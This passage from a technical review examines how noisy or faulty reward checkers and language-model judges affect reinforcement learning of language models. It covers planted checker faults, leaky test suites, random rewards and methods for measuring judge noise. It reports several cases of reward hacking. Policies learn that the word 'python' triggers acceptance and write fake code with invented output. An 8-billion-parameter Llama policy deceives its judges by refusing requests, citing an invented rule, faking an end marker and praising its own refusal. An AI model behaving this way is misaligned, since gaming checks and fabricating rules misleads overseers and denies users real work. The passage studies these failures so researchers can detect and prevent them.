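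With independent Gaussian error, the expected true reward is a fixed fraction s²/(s² + τ²) of the computed gain, so it could never fall as the computed reward rises. Kwa and colleagues attribute the fall to dependence between the error and the true reward. Errors can undermine selection even if they average zero at every level of true reward. In an example adapted from theirs, true rewards follow a standard Gaussian, and the scorer is exact except for responses with true rewards between −1 and 1, where its error has a standard deviation of 2. The highest scores then come almost entirely from mediocre responses with large positive errors, and the average true reward stays below 1 however strictly one selects by score.

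*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. Aouad and colleagues developed a model that includes the amount of preference data. In their model, the achievable gain grows as the square root of the divergence or of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. The logarithm arises because M comparisons cover at most 2M responses, and the best of N Gaussian draws lies about √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the mean. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons would therefore raise the limit set by the data by only about 12%. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model.

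### A checker with planted faults

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, added faults to an exact checker to see which ones do lasting damage. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B on decimal arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Training ran for 500 steps, with 64 new problems per step and four responses to each. Both models started at about 20% accuracy and reached about 90% with the exact checker. The table gives accuracy on 500 new problems after training.

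| Checker | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that contain a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

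Random errors and systematic false negatives mostly delayed learning. A model can avoid a systematic false negative by changing the format of its answers. In an extreme test, the checker rejected every answer written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that made the language detector misclassify its answers. Both then improved at arithmetic.

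Accuracy plateaued when the checker accepted wrong answers that were close to the correct one. By about step 50 it accepted nearly every wrong answer, so all four responses to a problem usually earned the same reward and had zero advantage. The "Certainly" rule had a similar effect, because the model opened with that word and then mostly reasoned correctly. Under the "python" rule, accuracy collapsed because the model wrote Python-like code followed by an invented output.

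The equation for random errors does not predict this collapse. In that equation, accuracy falls only if Youden's J is negative, and a checker that never rejects right answers has a J of at least 0. The equation assumes that all wrong answers are equally likely to pass, but this checker always accepted one kind of wrong answer, so the policy could raise its reward by producing more of them.

Egashira and colleagues then looked for what distinguishes runs that plateau from runs that collapse. They defined the *conditional advantage* of a trigger as the average advantage that responses containing it would get from the exact checker. It is positive if the trigger tends to appear in correct responses. They trained OLMo 51 more times, each time with a checker that accepted any response containing a particular three-word phrase. Four of the runs show the pattern.

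| Phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

Phrases associated with right answers led to plateaus, while phrases associated with wrong answers led to collapse if they were common at the start and did almost no harm if they were rare. A phrase that guarantees acceptance adds 0.8 to the expected reward when a model solves 20% of problems, but only 0.1 when it solves 90%. A rare phrase may therefore lose most of its reward advantage before it spreads.

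Initial error rates predicted the outcome less well. A checker that accepted close answers on only one side of the right one accepted fewer wrong answers at the start than the two-sided version, but training went worse, especially for OLMo. The main patterns also held across three random seeds and in a 32-billion-parameter model. The starting model matters too. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so that fault did not harm it.

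Using the exact checker on one step in ten repaired most of the damage from plateaus, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it on every second step. Responses usually still contained the triggers, along with correct reasoning. Once every response contains the trigger, the faulty checker gives them all the same reward, so only the steps that use the exact checker affect learning.

### Real test suites with gaps

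The faults in that study were deliberately easy to find. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested faults that occur naturally in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python tasks. Zhang preregistered the study, fixing the main hypotheses and analyses before collecting the data. One group of runs rewarded programs that passed the original tests, about three per task, and the other used about a hundred additional tests per task instead. Both groups trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 tasks for 400 steps, with five seeds each.

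The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but did little measurable harm. The runs with stronger tests scored 0.20 points higher on held-out tasks, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.74. Two other model families also stayed within the preregistered limit of 1.5 points. However, training added only 1.6 to 2.9 points to held-out scores, so a loss of 0.7 points, near the top of that interval, would be a sizeable share of the benefit.

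Some apparent false positives came from faults in the additional tests. Zhang audited all 2,821 in the main model's runs and found that about 48% were programs with real bugs. These bugs showed no sign of spreading during training. The share of rewarded programs that were false positives stayed flat, and the untrained model already made the same kinds of mistake. In the task with the most persistent false positives, each of the 55 confirmed bugs occurred in a different program.

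If a correct program and a buggy one both pass, they get the same reward, and the update doesn't favour either. The update favours the buggy program only when it passes and other attempts fail. Zhang found that in about 12% of the groups with any passing program, every program that passed was a false positive. But the bugs were specific to particular tasks, so no equivalent of "python" would earn a reward on every task. This probably explains much of the difference from Egashira and colleagues' results, though Zhang's runs were also short and the models small.

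### Policies trained against judges

A judge, unlike a set of unit tests, can have weaknesses that a policy can exploit on almost any prompt. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge and trained smaller Qwen3 judges to imitate its scores from 0 to 9. Some reasoned before scoring and others gave a score directly. Each reward was the judge's expected score, computed from its probability for each possible score. For a judge that scores directly, this removes all the resampled noise and leaves only persistent error.

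Every policy trained against a judge of that kind ended up severely reward hacking, or exploiting the judge's errors. Most policies reached the training judge's top score of 9 while their gold scores fell. With larger judges, gold scores peaked higher and fell later. Neither a KL penalty nor rubrics written by the gold judge prevented the fall.

Policies trained against reasoning judges earned high gold scores, but the best-studied one did so by deception. A Llama policy with 8 billion parameters learned to refuse the request, cite an invented rule against it, write a fake end-of-response marker and then add an assessment praising the refusal. The strategy also worked on another judge, GPT-4.1. On the creative-writing part of the benchmark Arena-Hard, the policy scored 89.6%, above several much stronger models. The gold judge made the same error, so its scores didn't reveal the problem. Liu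 and colleagues discovered the strategy by reading the outputs. Rewriting the gold judge's prompt to target it didn't stop it.

Agreement with the gold judge on ordinary responses did not predict these outcomes well. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, the 14-billion-parameter judge that scored directly reached 87.8, and the reasoning judge that trained the Llama policy reached 85.9. Reasoning judges trained without the gold judge's reasoning reached 85.1 and 86.0, but policies trained against them never received high scores from the gold judge. One possible explanation is that judges trained on the gold judge's reasoning also learned its blind spots.

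### Moving error between the two kinds

When engineers reuse a judge's first score for a response, the error in that score persists instead of being resampled. In *Learning to Present*, Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam (2026) reuse scores this way when training a model to make slides, so an identical slide always gets the same score.

Storing scores can still be useful. In their system, the reward for an action is the change in the deck's quality. Suppose a deck has ten slides, the model edits one, and each score from the judge has a standard deviation of 0.1. If the judge rescores every slide, the change in the average score has a standard deviation of about 0.045. Reusing stored scores for the nine unchanged slides lowers this to about 0.014, because those slides then add no noise to the change.

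A fixed error is a problem when a policy can produce the same responses many times. If it has 100 equally good responses to choose from and the judge's noise has a standard deviation of 1, the highest stored score will be about 2.5 too high, and training will reward that error again each time the policy repeats the response. If the judge scored each repeat afresh, the errors would average out. This problem hardly affects long responses, because a policy rarely repeats them.

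Fixing a judge's random seed also makes its score repeatable, but the effect on training depends on how often the seed changes. Suppose a judge accepts response A with probability 0.7 and response B with probability 0.6. The software draws a number between 0 and 1 and accepts a response if the number is below that response's probability. With separate draws, the difference between the two verdicts averages 0.1 and has a variance of 0.45. With one shared draw, the average stays the same but the variance falls to 0.09, because B never passes when A fails. Sharing a seed within a group of responses and changing it for the next group therefore reduces noise without adding persistent error. If the seed never changes, the draw might always be 0.5, and the judge would accept both responses every time. Sharing a seed also helps less if the judge writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, because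 the reasoning for the two responses soon diverges.

Randomizing the scoring procedure turns part of the persistent error into resampled noise. Suppose one judge overrates bulleted lists by 2 points and another underrates them by 1. Using only the first judge creates a persistent error of +2. Picking one of the two at random for each call leaves a persistent error of +0.5, plus noise with a standard deviation of 1.5. Varying the prompt wording or the order of rubric items does the same for errors that depend on them. As with ensembles, errors shared by all the versions remain.

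An experiment by Egashira and colleagues suggests that this trade can be worthwhile. They applied the "python" rule only some of the time. At 80%, accuracy no longer collapsed completely, and the Qwen model began to recover after about 100 steps. At 50%, training went almost as well as with the exact checker. A wrong answer containing the trigger then earned 0.5 on average, so ordinary answers earned more once the model got more than half of them right.

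## Why do experiments disagree about how much reward error is tolerable?

Experiments disagree largely because they corrupt rewards in different ways and measure the damage on different models and benchmarks. Flipping the rewards of a whole group of responses does less harm than flipping the same share of individual responses, and persistent errors in the answer key are a different problem from either. Several of the best-known results come from Qwen models tested on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems. One Qwen model improved by 21 points on that benchmark when trained with random rewards, so a good score there is weak evidence of a good reward.

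### Flipping whole groups or single responses

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems, with four responses to each. For a random share of the problems, they flipped the rewards of all four responses, so that right answers earned 0 and wrong ones earned 1. With exact rewards, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 5% to a peak of 75.85%. With rewards flipped on 40% of the problems, it peaked at 72.02%, and with 50%, training failed. Llama-3.1-8B learned less even from exact rewards, and its accuracy fell to zero when rewards were flipped on 30% of the problems.

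Most of the gain of about 70 points didn't depend on checking answers, so comparing the 3.8-point loss with the whole gain makes the loss look too small. In another run, Lv and colleagues ignored correctness and rewarded phrases common in good reasoning, such as "we know that", and the same Qwen model peaked at 70.21% before declining. Checking answers therefore added less than 6 points to the peak, and flipping 40% of the rewards removed about two-thirds of that. The low starting point also exaggerates the gain. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, measured untrained Qwen2.5-7B at 41.6% with a different prompt, so some of the climb from 5% probably came from the model learning to present its answers in the expected form.

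*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* compares several ways of flipping test results on the same task. Qwen3-8B wrote Python programs for 374 problems, with 16 responses per prompt and no KL penalty, and the reward was the share of three unit tests that a program passed. Without flips, the average validation reward late in training was 89.0 out of 100. Flipping every test result for a whole group of 16 responses lowered that average by less than 1 point at rates of up to 20%, and by 2 points at 30%. Flipping 10% of individual responses or individual test results lowered the best scores of Qwen3-8B and another model, GLM4-9B, by 3.0 to 4.6 points. The whole-group results average three to six runs per setting, but the 95% interval at 20% flips still runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Each result for individual flips comes from only one or two runs.

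Whole-group flips do less harm than individual flips because of how GRPO computes advantages. A whole-group flip turns each reward r into 1 − r, which reverses the sign of every advantage but leaves its size unchanged. If this happens with probability p, the average advantage is (1 − 2p) times the exact one, or 80% of it at p = 0.1. If all 16 responses in a group are right, a whole-group flip makes them all look wrong, and the advantages stay at zero. With individual flips at 10%, at least one response will look wrong 81% of the time, and if only one does, its advantage is −3.9. These false advantages average to zero, but they become more common as the model improves and more groups are entirely right.

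Individual flips also weaken the true signal more than whole-group flips do on prompts that the model nearly always solves. The average gap in advantage between right and wrong responses is J/σ(p), which equals 4.1 for exact rewards when 15 of 16 responses are right. Whole-group flips at 10% reduce this gap to 3.3, and individual flips at the same rate reduce it to about 2.2, although J is 0.8 in both cases.

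Lv and colleagues chose whole-problem flips because they expected flips of individual responses to only slow learning. The Qwen3-8B runs with individual flips fit that view, since they reached their best scores near the end of training and might have improved further. But in the single GLM4-9B run with individual flips, the score peaked at step 59 and then fell by 3 points, which slower learning doesn't explain.

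Real checkers probably fall between the two designs. Gupta and Joshi cite a measurement by Xin in which a checker's errors had a correlation of 0.53 within groups of eight responses, though part of that correlation may come from the difficulty of the prompt the responses share.

Llama's collapse at 30% flips is harder to explain, because J is then 0.4, which predicts only slower learning. The training algorithm may have contributed. Lv and colleagues used PPO, which takes its baseline from a second network that predicts the reward. Suppose a model solves 10% of problems and the rewards are flipped on 30% of them, whether solved or not. The average reward is 0.34. If the second network predicts that average, four wrong responses to a flipped problem each get an advantage of about +0.66. GRPO would give them zero, because their rewards are equal. Under PPO, wrong responses still have a slightly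 negative advantage on average, −0.04, but individual advantages vary widely, and a weak model produces many groups in which every answer is wrong.

### Answer keys that stay wrong

Shao and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on labels that were all supposed to be wrong, taken from the model's own mistaken answers. Accuracy on MATH-500 still rose by 24.1 points, compared with 29.1 for correct labels. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, inspected 20 of these labels and found that eight were right, some because the problem had several valid answers and others because the software had failed to recognize an equivalent form.

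Zhu and Kang then screened the whole set with GPT-5 Pro and manual checks, removed 16.4% of the labels, and trained the same model on the remaining 12,769 problems. It scored 9.0 points below a model trained on correct labels, compared with 5 points in the original experiment, and no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. Zhu and Kang chose their own batch size and learning rate, so removing the labels may not explain the whole difference between the two studies.

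The average drop in score across several mathematics benchmarks grew with the share of wrong labels, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%. When half the labels were wrong, five modified algorithms, including Dr. GRPO, scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below ordinary GRPO with correct labels. The model trained on entirely wrong labels still beat the untrained model when each had one attempt per problem. With several attempts it scored up to 6.1 points lower than the untrained model, which suggests that training had mainly concentrated probability on answers the model already favoured.

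A wrong label rejects every right answer to its problem and accepts a particular wrong one each time the problem comes up in training. The wrong answers here were ones the model tended to give anyway, so it found them easily, and its average training reward was 149% higher than with correct labels. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, by contrast, each problem came up about 33 times, with new noise each time. At a 20% flip rate, about seven of those times would reverse the update, and the other 26 would outweigh them. None of these studies varies only whether the errors recur, so comparing their results doesn't isolate the effect of recurrence.

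Training on real annotation errors lowered scores by similar amounts. Zhu and Kang took 600 questions from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and corrected 372 of them. Models with 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower when trained on the original labels than on the corrected ones.

Lv and colleagues found more tolerance for error with reward models, whose errors also persist. On open-ended questions, a policy trained with an 85%-accurate reward model had a net win rate only 4 points above one trained with a 75%-accurate model, but 25 points above one trained with a 65%-accurate model. Accuracy may not be the only cause of the larger gap, because the 65% model also gave scores that were much closer together.

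### A gain from random rewards

Shao and colleagues gave each response a 50% chance of being rewarded, regardless of its content. After 300 steps, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 had risen from 49.4% to 70.8%, compared with 78.5% after training with correct rewards. Other reward probabilities, from 0.1% to 70%, produced similar gains at different speeds. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse.

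Rewards assigned by coin flip are independent of the response, so the average update is zero. Random drift could change the model, but there is no obvious reason for the drift to improve it. The size of the gain also depends on the details of the experiment. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, an early account by one of the researchers, reports gains of 15.8 points for random rewards and 24.6 for correct ones. In a 2026 revision of the abstract, Shao and colleagues say that gains from random rewards don't reflect genuine improvements in capability.

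### How ratio clipping could favour existing habits

Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to ratio clipping, the limit on how far an update can move a token's probability. PPO and GRPO can take several gradient steps on one batch of responses. Let π_old be the policy that wrote the batch and π_new the policy after some of those steps. For each token, the ratio ρ = π_new/π_old starts at 1. With advantage A, the trainer maximizes

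min(ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

where clip replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. A common choice is ε = 0.2, which gives a range of 0.8 to 1.2. With random rewards, the bias arises as follows:

1. If A is positive, the gradient vanishes once ρ exceeds 1.2. If A is negative, it vanishes once ρ falls below 0.8. Gradients that pull the ratio back towards the range still count.
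2. Random rewards make positive and negative advantages equally likely, so inside the range they cancel on average. Above 1.2 only the negative ones count, and the average push is downwards. Below 0.8 only the positive ones count, and the average push is upwards.
3. A token with an old probability of 0.9 would need a probability of 1.08 to exceed the upper limit, which is impossible. It can therefore receive the upward push but never the downward one. A token with an old probability of 0.1 exceeds the limit at 0.12, so a small rise is enough to trigger the downward push.

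On average, clipping makes likely tokens even more likely, which strengthens the model's habits. For example, Qwen2.5-Math-7B often reasons in Python code, although it can't run the code. Before training, it did this in 65% of its responses, and 60.9% of those were right, compared with 28.0% of the others. After training with spurious rewards, it used code in about 90% or more of its responses. Without clipping, random rewards brought little or no improvement on average.

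The increase in code use can explain only part of the gain. If the accuracy of responses with and without code had stayed the same, raising the share with code from 65% to 90% would have lifted overall accuracy from 49.4% to only 57.6%, about 8 of the 21 points gained. Even a model that always used code would have reached only 60.9%, so at least one kind of response must also have become more accurate.

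In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute that clipping supplies a useful signal. They prove an upper bound on the clipping correction and conclude that the correction is too small to matter directly. They argue that clipping makes the policy less varied, which doesn't by itself improve accuracy. They also report gains from random rewards on Llama and QwQ models.

The bound doesn't settle the question. It shrinks with the step size, but for small steps it is also proportional to 1/π_min, where π_min is the smallest probability of any token. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, π_min is at most 1/150,000, so the bound can be very loose. Even a small bias could accumulate over hundreds of updates when the rewards provide no other consistent direction. The reported gains on Llama are a stronger objection to explanations that apply only to Qwen. However, Chen and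 colleagues also cite work by Oertell and colleagues in which random rewards did not consistently improve reasoning and sometimes harmed it.

### Contamination and model strength

A different explanation is that Qwen had seen the test problems during pretraining. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the remaining text for 54.6% of the problems, while Llama-3.1-8B did so for 3.8%. On a benchmark free of leaked problems, only correct rewards gave stable gains.

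Shao and colleagues' results on AIME, an annual mathematics competition, suggest the same thing. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 10.2 points on the 2024 problems. On the 2025 problems, which appeared after the model's training data cutoff, changes under the weak and spurious rewards ranged from −0.4 to +4.5 points. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so 4.5 points is between one and two problems.

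Contamination could explain why the model has memorized answers for random rewards to bring out, but not why training pushes the model towards them. Clipping could provide that push, so both explanations could be true. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for the memorized answers inside the network and identifies layers that it links to recall. However, it counts every question that the model gets wrong before training and right afterwards as leaked. A model could also start solving a problem because its reasoning or formatting improved, so the analysis assumes part of what it is meant to show.

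There is also evidence that a model's existing ability matters even without leaked answers. In *Mirage or Method?* (2025), spurious rewards helped a Llama model on two reasoning tasks but not on the others, and it rarely used code on either of the two. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) tested the role of pretraining more directly by giving Llama further pretraining on mathematical text. Llama then behaved much more like Qwen during reinforcement learning. Qwen's tolerance of noise is therefore probably due to mathematical pretraining, which gave Qwen2.5-Math about a trillion extra tokens.

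Existing ability, leaked problems and clipping may all contribute, and no experiment has separated their effects. Whatever the explanation, correct rewards beat random ones by only 7.7 points in Shao and colleagues' main experiment, so most of the improvement on that model and benchmark doesn't measure what the model learned from the reward.

### Comparing the experiments

The table sets the main results side by side. The losses are in percentage points relative to training with exact rewards or correct labels.

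| Study | Error | Model and training | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lv and colleagues | Flips for 40% of problems | Qwen2.5-7B, PPO, no KL penalty | 3.8 |
| *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* | Flips for 20% of groups, redrawn at each visit | Qwen3-8B, GRPO, no KL penalty | Under 1 |
| *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* | Flips for 10% of individual responses, redrawn at each visit | Qwen3-8B, GRPO, no KL penalty | 3.6 |
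| Zhu and Kang | Wrong labels for 10% to 100% of problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GRPO | 1.5 to 9.8 |
| El Mansouri and colleagues | Flips for individual responses at several rates | Several models, GRPO with a KL penalty and no clipping | 0.2 to 30.7 |

The largest losses come from the one study that combined individual flips with a KL penalty and no clipping. The lack of clipping probably mattered more than the penalty, which was small. Clipping limits the damage a noisy update can do, and it may also create an apparent gain from random rewards.

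Training length also matters, because a delay in learning looks like a permanent loss of accuracy if training stops early. Rad and colleagues' theory predicts that accuracy catches up after more updates, but Mitsuhashi and colleagues tested it by sampling more responses per prompt. Extra responses make each update less noisy but don't restore the part of the average advantage that checker errors remove, so an accuracy gap that remains when more responses are sampled doesn't contradict the theory.

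### Controls for a noise experiment

Gupta and Joshi propose a reporting protocol with several items that address these disagreements. One is to include runs with random rewards and runs with rewards for format alone, which show how much a model improves without any information about correctness. The noisy run can then be judged by how much of the remaining improvement it keeps. Hidden signals can distort this baseline. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, flipping half of all groups should have removed any information about correctness, yet the best score rose from about 49 to 60. The flips had left a penalty for missing code intact, so the model could still learn to produce code in the right format.

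The protocol also requires more than one model family and benchmarks that appeared after the model's training data ended. Of the 46 studies in the survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model. Labels also need an audit, because sets of "correct" and "wrong" labels may each contain some of the other.

Measuring losses this small requires several runs per setting. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, scores typically varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 1 point. Detecting a true loss of 1 point with 80% probability would take about 16 runs with noise and 16 without. At the study's 64 GPU-hours per run, a single comparison would take about 2,000 GPU-hours. More runs wouldn't remove the uncertainty from having only 90 validation problems.

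Experiments can reach different conclusions depending on whether they report the best checkpoint or the last. When Llama-3.1-8B trained on the same programming task, its best score was 65.8 with exact rewards and 65.1 with 10% whole-group flips. Its final scores were 50.5 and 54.2, so noise appears slightly harmful by the best score and helpful by the final score. The number of attempts measured per problem can also change the conclusion. The wrong labels in Zhu and Kang's experiment raised accuracy on one attempt but reduced the number of problems the model could solve in several.

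Finally, an experiment should track the true reward alongside the computed one, and measure the checker's errors on the policy's own responses at the start and end of training. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* shows why in two runs that replaced the unit tests with a language-model judge. The policy's validation reward on real tests peaked at 87.1 with a 30-billion-parameter judge. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 70.4 and then fell to 65.2, while the scores from the judge kept rising. Both judges accepted more than 90% of correct results, so measuring only that rate would not have revealed the problem.

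## How noisy are language-model judges, and what does repeated scoring buy?

A single score from a judge can contain almost as much noise as information about which of several responses is better. Averaging a few scores of the same response removes most of this noise. But there is little evidence that averaging leads to a better policy, partly because the most direct training experiment used the most common score instead of the mean.

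### Measuring a judge's noise

To measure the noise, score N responses to a prompt J times each, with the judge set up as it will be in training. The calculation then has four steps:

1. Compute the variance of each response's J scores, dividing by J − 1. The average over responses estimates σ², the variance of the resampled noise in one call.
2. Compute each response's mean score and the variance of these N means, dividing by N − 1.
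3. Subtract σ²/J, the noise that remains in a mean of J calls. The result estimates the variance of the judge's expected scores.
4. Divide that variance by σ² to get the signal-to-noise ratio. (Some definitions take the square root.)

The subtraction in step 3 matters most for poor judges. If a judge ignored the response, the means of four calls would still have a variance of σ²/4, so without the subtraction its ratio would appear to be 0.25 instead of 0.

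The invented scores for responses A, B and C from the first section can serve as an example.

| Response | Four scores | Mean | Variance of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8, 6, 7, 8 | 7.25 | 0.92 |
| B | 5, 7, 6, 5 | 5.75 | 0.92 |
| C | 7, 9, 8, 8 | 8.00 | 0.67 |

The average of the last column is 0.83, which estimates σ². The three means have a variance of 1.31. Subtracting 0.83/4 leaves 1.10, and dividing by 0.83 gives a signal-to-noise ratio of about 1.3.

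That ratio looks respectable, but C had the lowest true reward of the three. The "signal" is the spread of the judge's expected scores, which includes persistent error. If that error is unrelated to the true reward, step 3 estimates s² + τ², not s². In this example the error is related to the true reward, and the expected scores correlate at −0.33 with the true rewards. A low ratio is a good reason to reject a judge, but a high ratio doesn't show that the judge measures the right thing. To show that, its scores must be compared with expert ratings or known answers.

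Three responses are far too few for a reliable estimate. If the scores are roughly Gaussian, 100 prompts with eight responses each and four calls per response would give 3,200 scores, enough to estimate σ² to within about 3% and the variance of the means to within about 5%. The variances should be computed within each prompt and then averaged across prompts, because group-based training cancels differences between prompts.

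Studies of judges often report the *intraclass correlation* instead, which is the share of the variance in single scores that comes from differences between the items scored. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, reports 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini, which correspond to signal-to-noise ratios of about 1.4 and 3.4. But the items were answers to 29 different questions, so these figures count differences between questions as signal. The mean scores of the two answers to a question differed on average by only 0.19 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini, while repeated scores for one answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6. Even a gap of 0.36 gives a signal-to-noise ratio of only about 0.2. Yagubyan chose closely matched answers, so this is a hard case, but training also has to compare answers by the same model to the same question.

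### Where the variation comes from

Sampling temperature is the most obvious source of noise. Yagubyan also had the two judges choose the better answer to each question fifty times. At temperature 1, an average of 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict on that question. At temperature 0, the figure was 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan attributes the remaining variation to the provider's systems, where rounding can depend on how the hardware batches requests. However, Yagubyan also randomized which answer came first, so a judge that favoured the first position would change its verdict even if its output were deterministic. On one question, GPT-4.1-mini changed its verdict half the time at temperature 0, which is consistent with this kind of bias.

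Lail and Markham give cleaner evidence because their judge scored each response separately. Averaging eight calls at temperature 0 raised its accuracy from 72.5% to 77.1%, so the calls must sometimes have returned different scores for the same response. But when Zheng and colleagues scored travel plans at temperature 0, Gemini-3-Flash gave identical scores to identical inputs, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash's scores had variances of up to 1.77 on a ten-point scale.

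If a judge reasons before it scores, much of the randomness moves into the reasoning. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, examined the probabilities that GPT-4o assigned to each score from 1 to 9. The standard deviation of this distribution averaged about 0.8 points when the judge scored immediately and 0.3 when it wrote an explanation first, because the finished explanation largely determines the score. A different explanation could have led to a different score, but the study used only one per response, so the 0.3 figure leaves out that variation.

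The wording of the judge's instructions can also affect its verdicts. Yagubyan reworded the instructions without changing their meaning and tried both versions on ten questions with both judges. The most common verdict changed in 5 of the 20 cases, though some changes could be due to chance, since each verdict came from only 20 trials. The instructions usually stay the same during training, so any error caused by their wording persists.

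Changing the order or wording of a response can affect its score more than repeating the call does. Zheng and colleagues took 60 travel plans for groups of two to eight people and wrote 55 versions of each, changing the order, phrasing or layout but not the content. For medium- and high-quality plans for eight people, five identical calls produced scores with an average variance of 0.42. Across the rewritten versions, the variance was 1.10. In one case, changing which traveller the plan discussed first raised Gemini's score from 3.5 to 5.5. Scoring the same text again would not reveal this error, and a policy could learn to write in the order that the judge scores higher.

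The judge's scores vary partly because the implicit weights it gives to each traveller's needs shift between calls. Zheng and colleagues point out that averaging many calls only converges on the judge's average weighting, which may not be the one the designer intended.

### When noise exceeds the differences within a group

Judge noise exceeds the quality differences in a group when the signal-to-noise ratio falls below 1. The earlier figures for the chance that a response one standard deviation above the group's mean gets a positive advantage came from a formula that Zheng and colleagues derive for independent Gaussian errors:

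Φ(√SNR / √(1 − 1/n))

Here Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, n is the group size, and SNR is the variance of the true rewards divided by the variance of the error. With eight responses, the probability falls from 86% at an SNR of 1 to 78% at an SNR of 0.5. Most responses are less than one standard deviation from the mean, so their advantages have the wrong sign more often.

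Suppose eight plans have true scores with a standard deviation of half a point, and the judge's errors are as large as those measured for groups of eight travellers. The formula gives a probability of 80% if we count only the variation between identical calls, and 69% if we also count the effect of presentation. Unlimited calls would remove the variation between identical calls but not the effect of presentation, so the probability could rise only to about 74%.

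### Agreement between sixteen rankings

Patel and colleagues tested a judge's consistency on ordinary prompts, using the same two models as in their main training experiment. For each of 1,000 prompts, Qwen2.5-7B wrote eight responses, and Qwen3-30B-A3B scored each response sixteen times from 1 to 10. They treated the sixteen rounds of scoring as separate judges, each ranking the eight responses, and measured agreement between the rankings with *Kendall's W*.

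To compute W, give each response a rank in every call and add up its ranks. If the calls agree, the totals differ widely. If they don't, high and low ranks offset each other and the totals are similar. Let S be the sum of the squared differences between the totals and their mean. Then

W = 12S / (J² · (N³ − N))

The formula divides S by its largest possible value, so W is 1 when all J rankings are identical. For random rankings, W averages 1/J.

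In the example of A, B and C, the lowest score in each call gets rank 1, and A and C share ranks 2 and 3 in the fourth call. The rank totals are 8.5 for A, 5 for B and 10.5 for C, so S is 15.5. Four identical rankings would give totals of 4, 8 and 12, and an S of 32. W is therefore 15.5/32, or about 0.48. A standard correction for the tie raises it to 0.52.

The median prompt in Patel and colleagues' data had a Kendall's W of 0.614. With J calls per prompt, the average rank correlation between two calls is (J · W − 1)/(J − 1), which is 0.59 here. If the scores are roughly Gaussian, this corresponds to a signal-to-noise ratio of about 1.5. A single score would then correlate with the judge's expected score at 0.77, the mean of four scores at 0.93, and the mean of sixteen at 0.98. These correlations would be lower for the roughly half of prompts with a W below the median.

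Patel and colleagues conjecture that stable training needs a W of at least 0.9, which corresponds to a ratio of about 9. They don't test this threshold, and there is no obvious reason to expect a sharp cutoff, since resampled noise also averages out over many updates.

The same response sometimes received scores as far apart as 2 and 10, and the standard deviation for a single response reached about 4.5, close to the maximum possible on this scale. The judge's instructions may be partly responsible, because they called for the lowest score if a response violated any one of five requirements, such as factual accuracy or avoiding verbosity. If it is unclear whether a response breaks such a rule, the judge may score it 1 on one call and 9 on the next. Deducting a few points for each violation would produce much less noise.

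### Repeated scoring on benchmarks

On RewardBench 2, a test of judges, each example has four responses, one of which is right. Lail and Markham had GPT-5.4 score the responses in 1,753 examples. The model picked the right one 71.7% of the time with one call per response and 81.5% with the mean of eight. Smaller models gained more. The smallest, GPT-5.4 nano, rose by 19.1 points to 71.4%, about the same as the full model with one call. About 70% of the gain came with the first three calls. Three calls achieve 76% of the reduction in noise variance that eight do, so this is close to what one would expect if the gain depended on reducing that variance.

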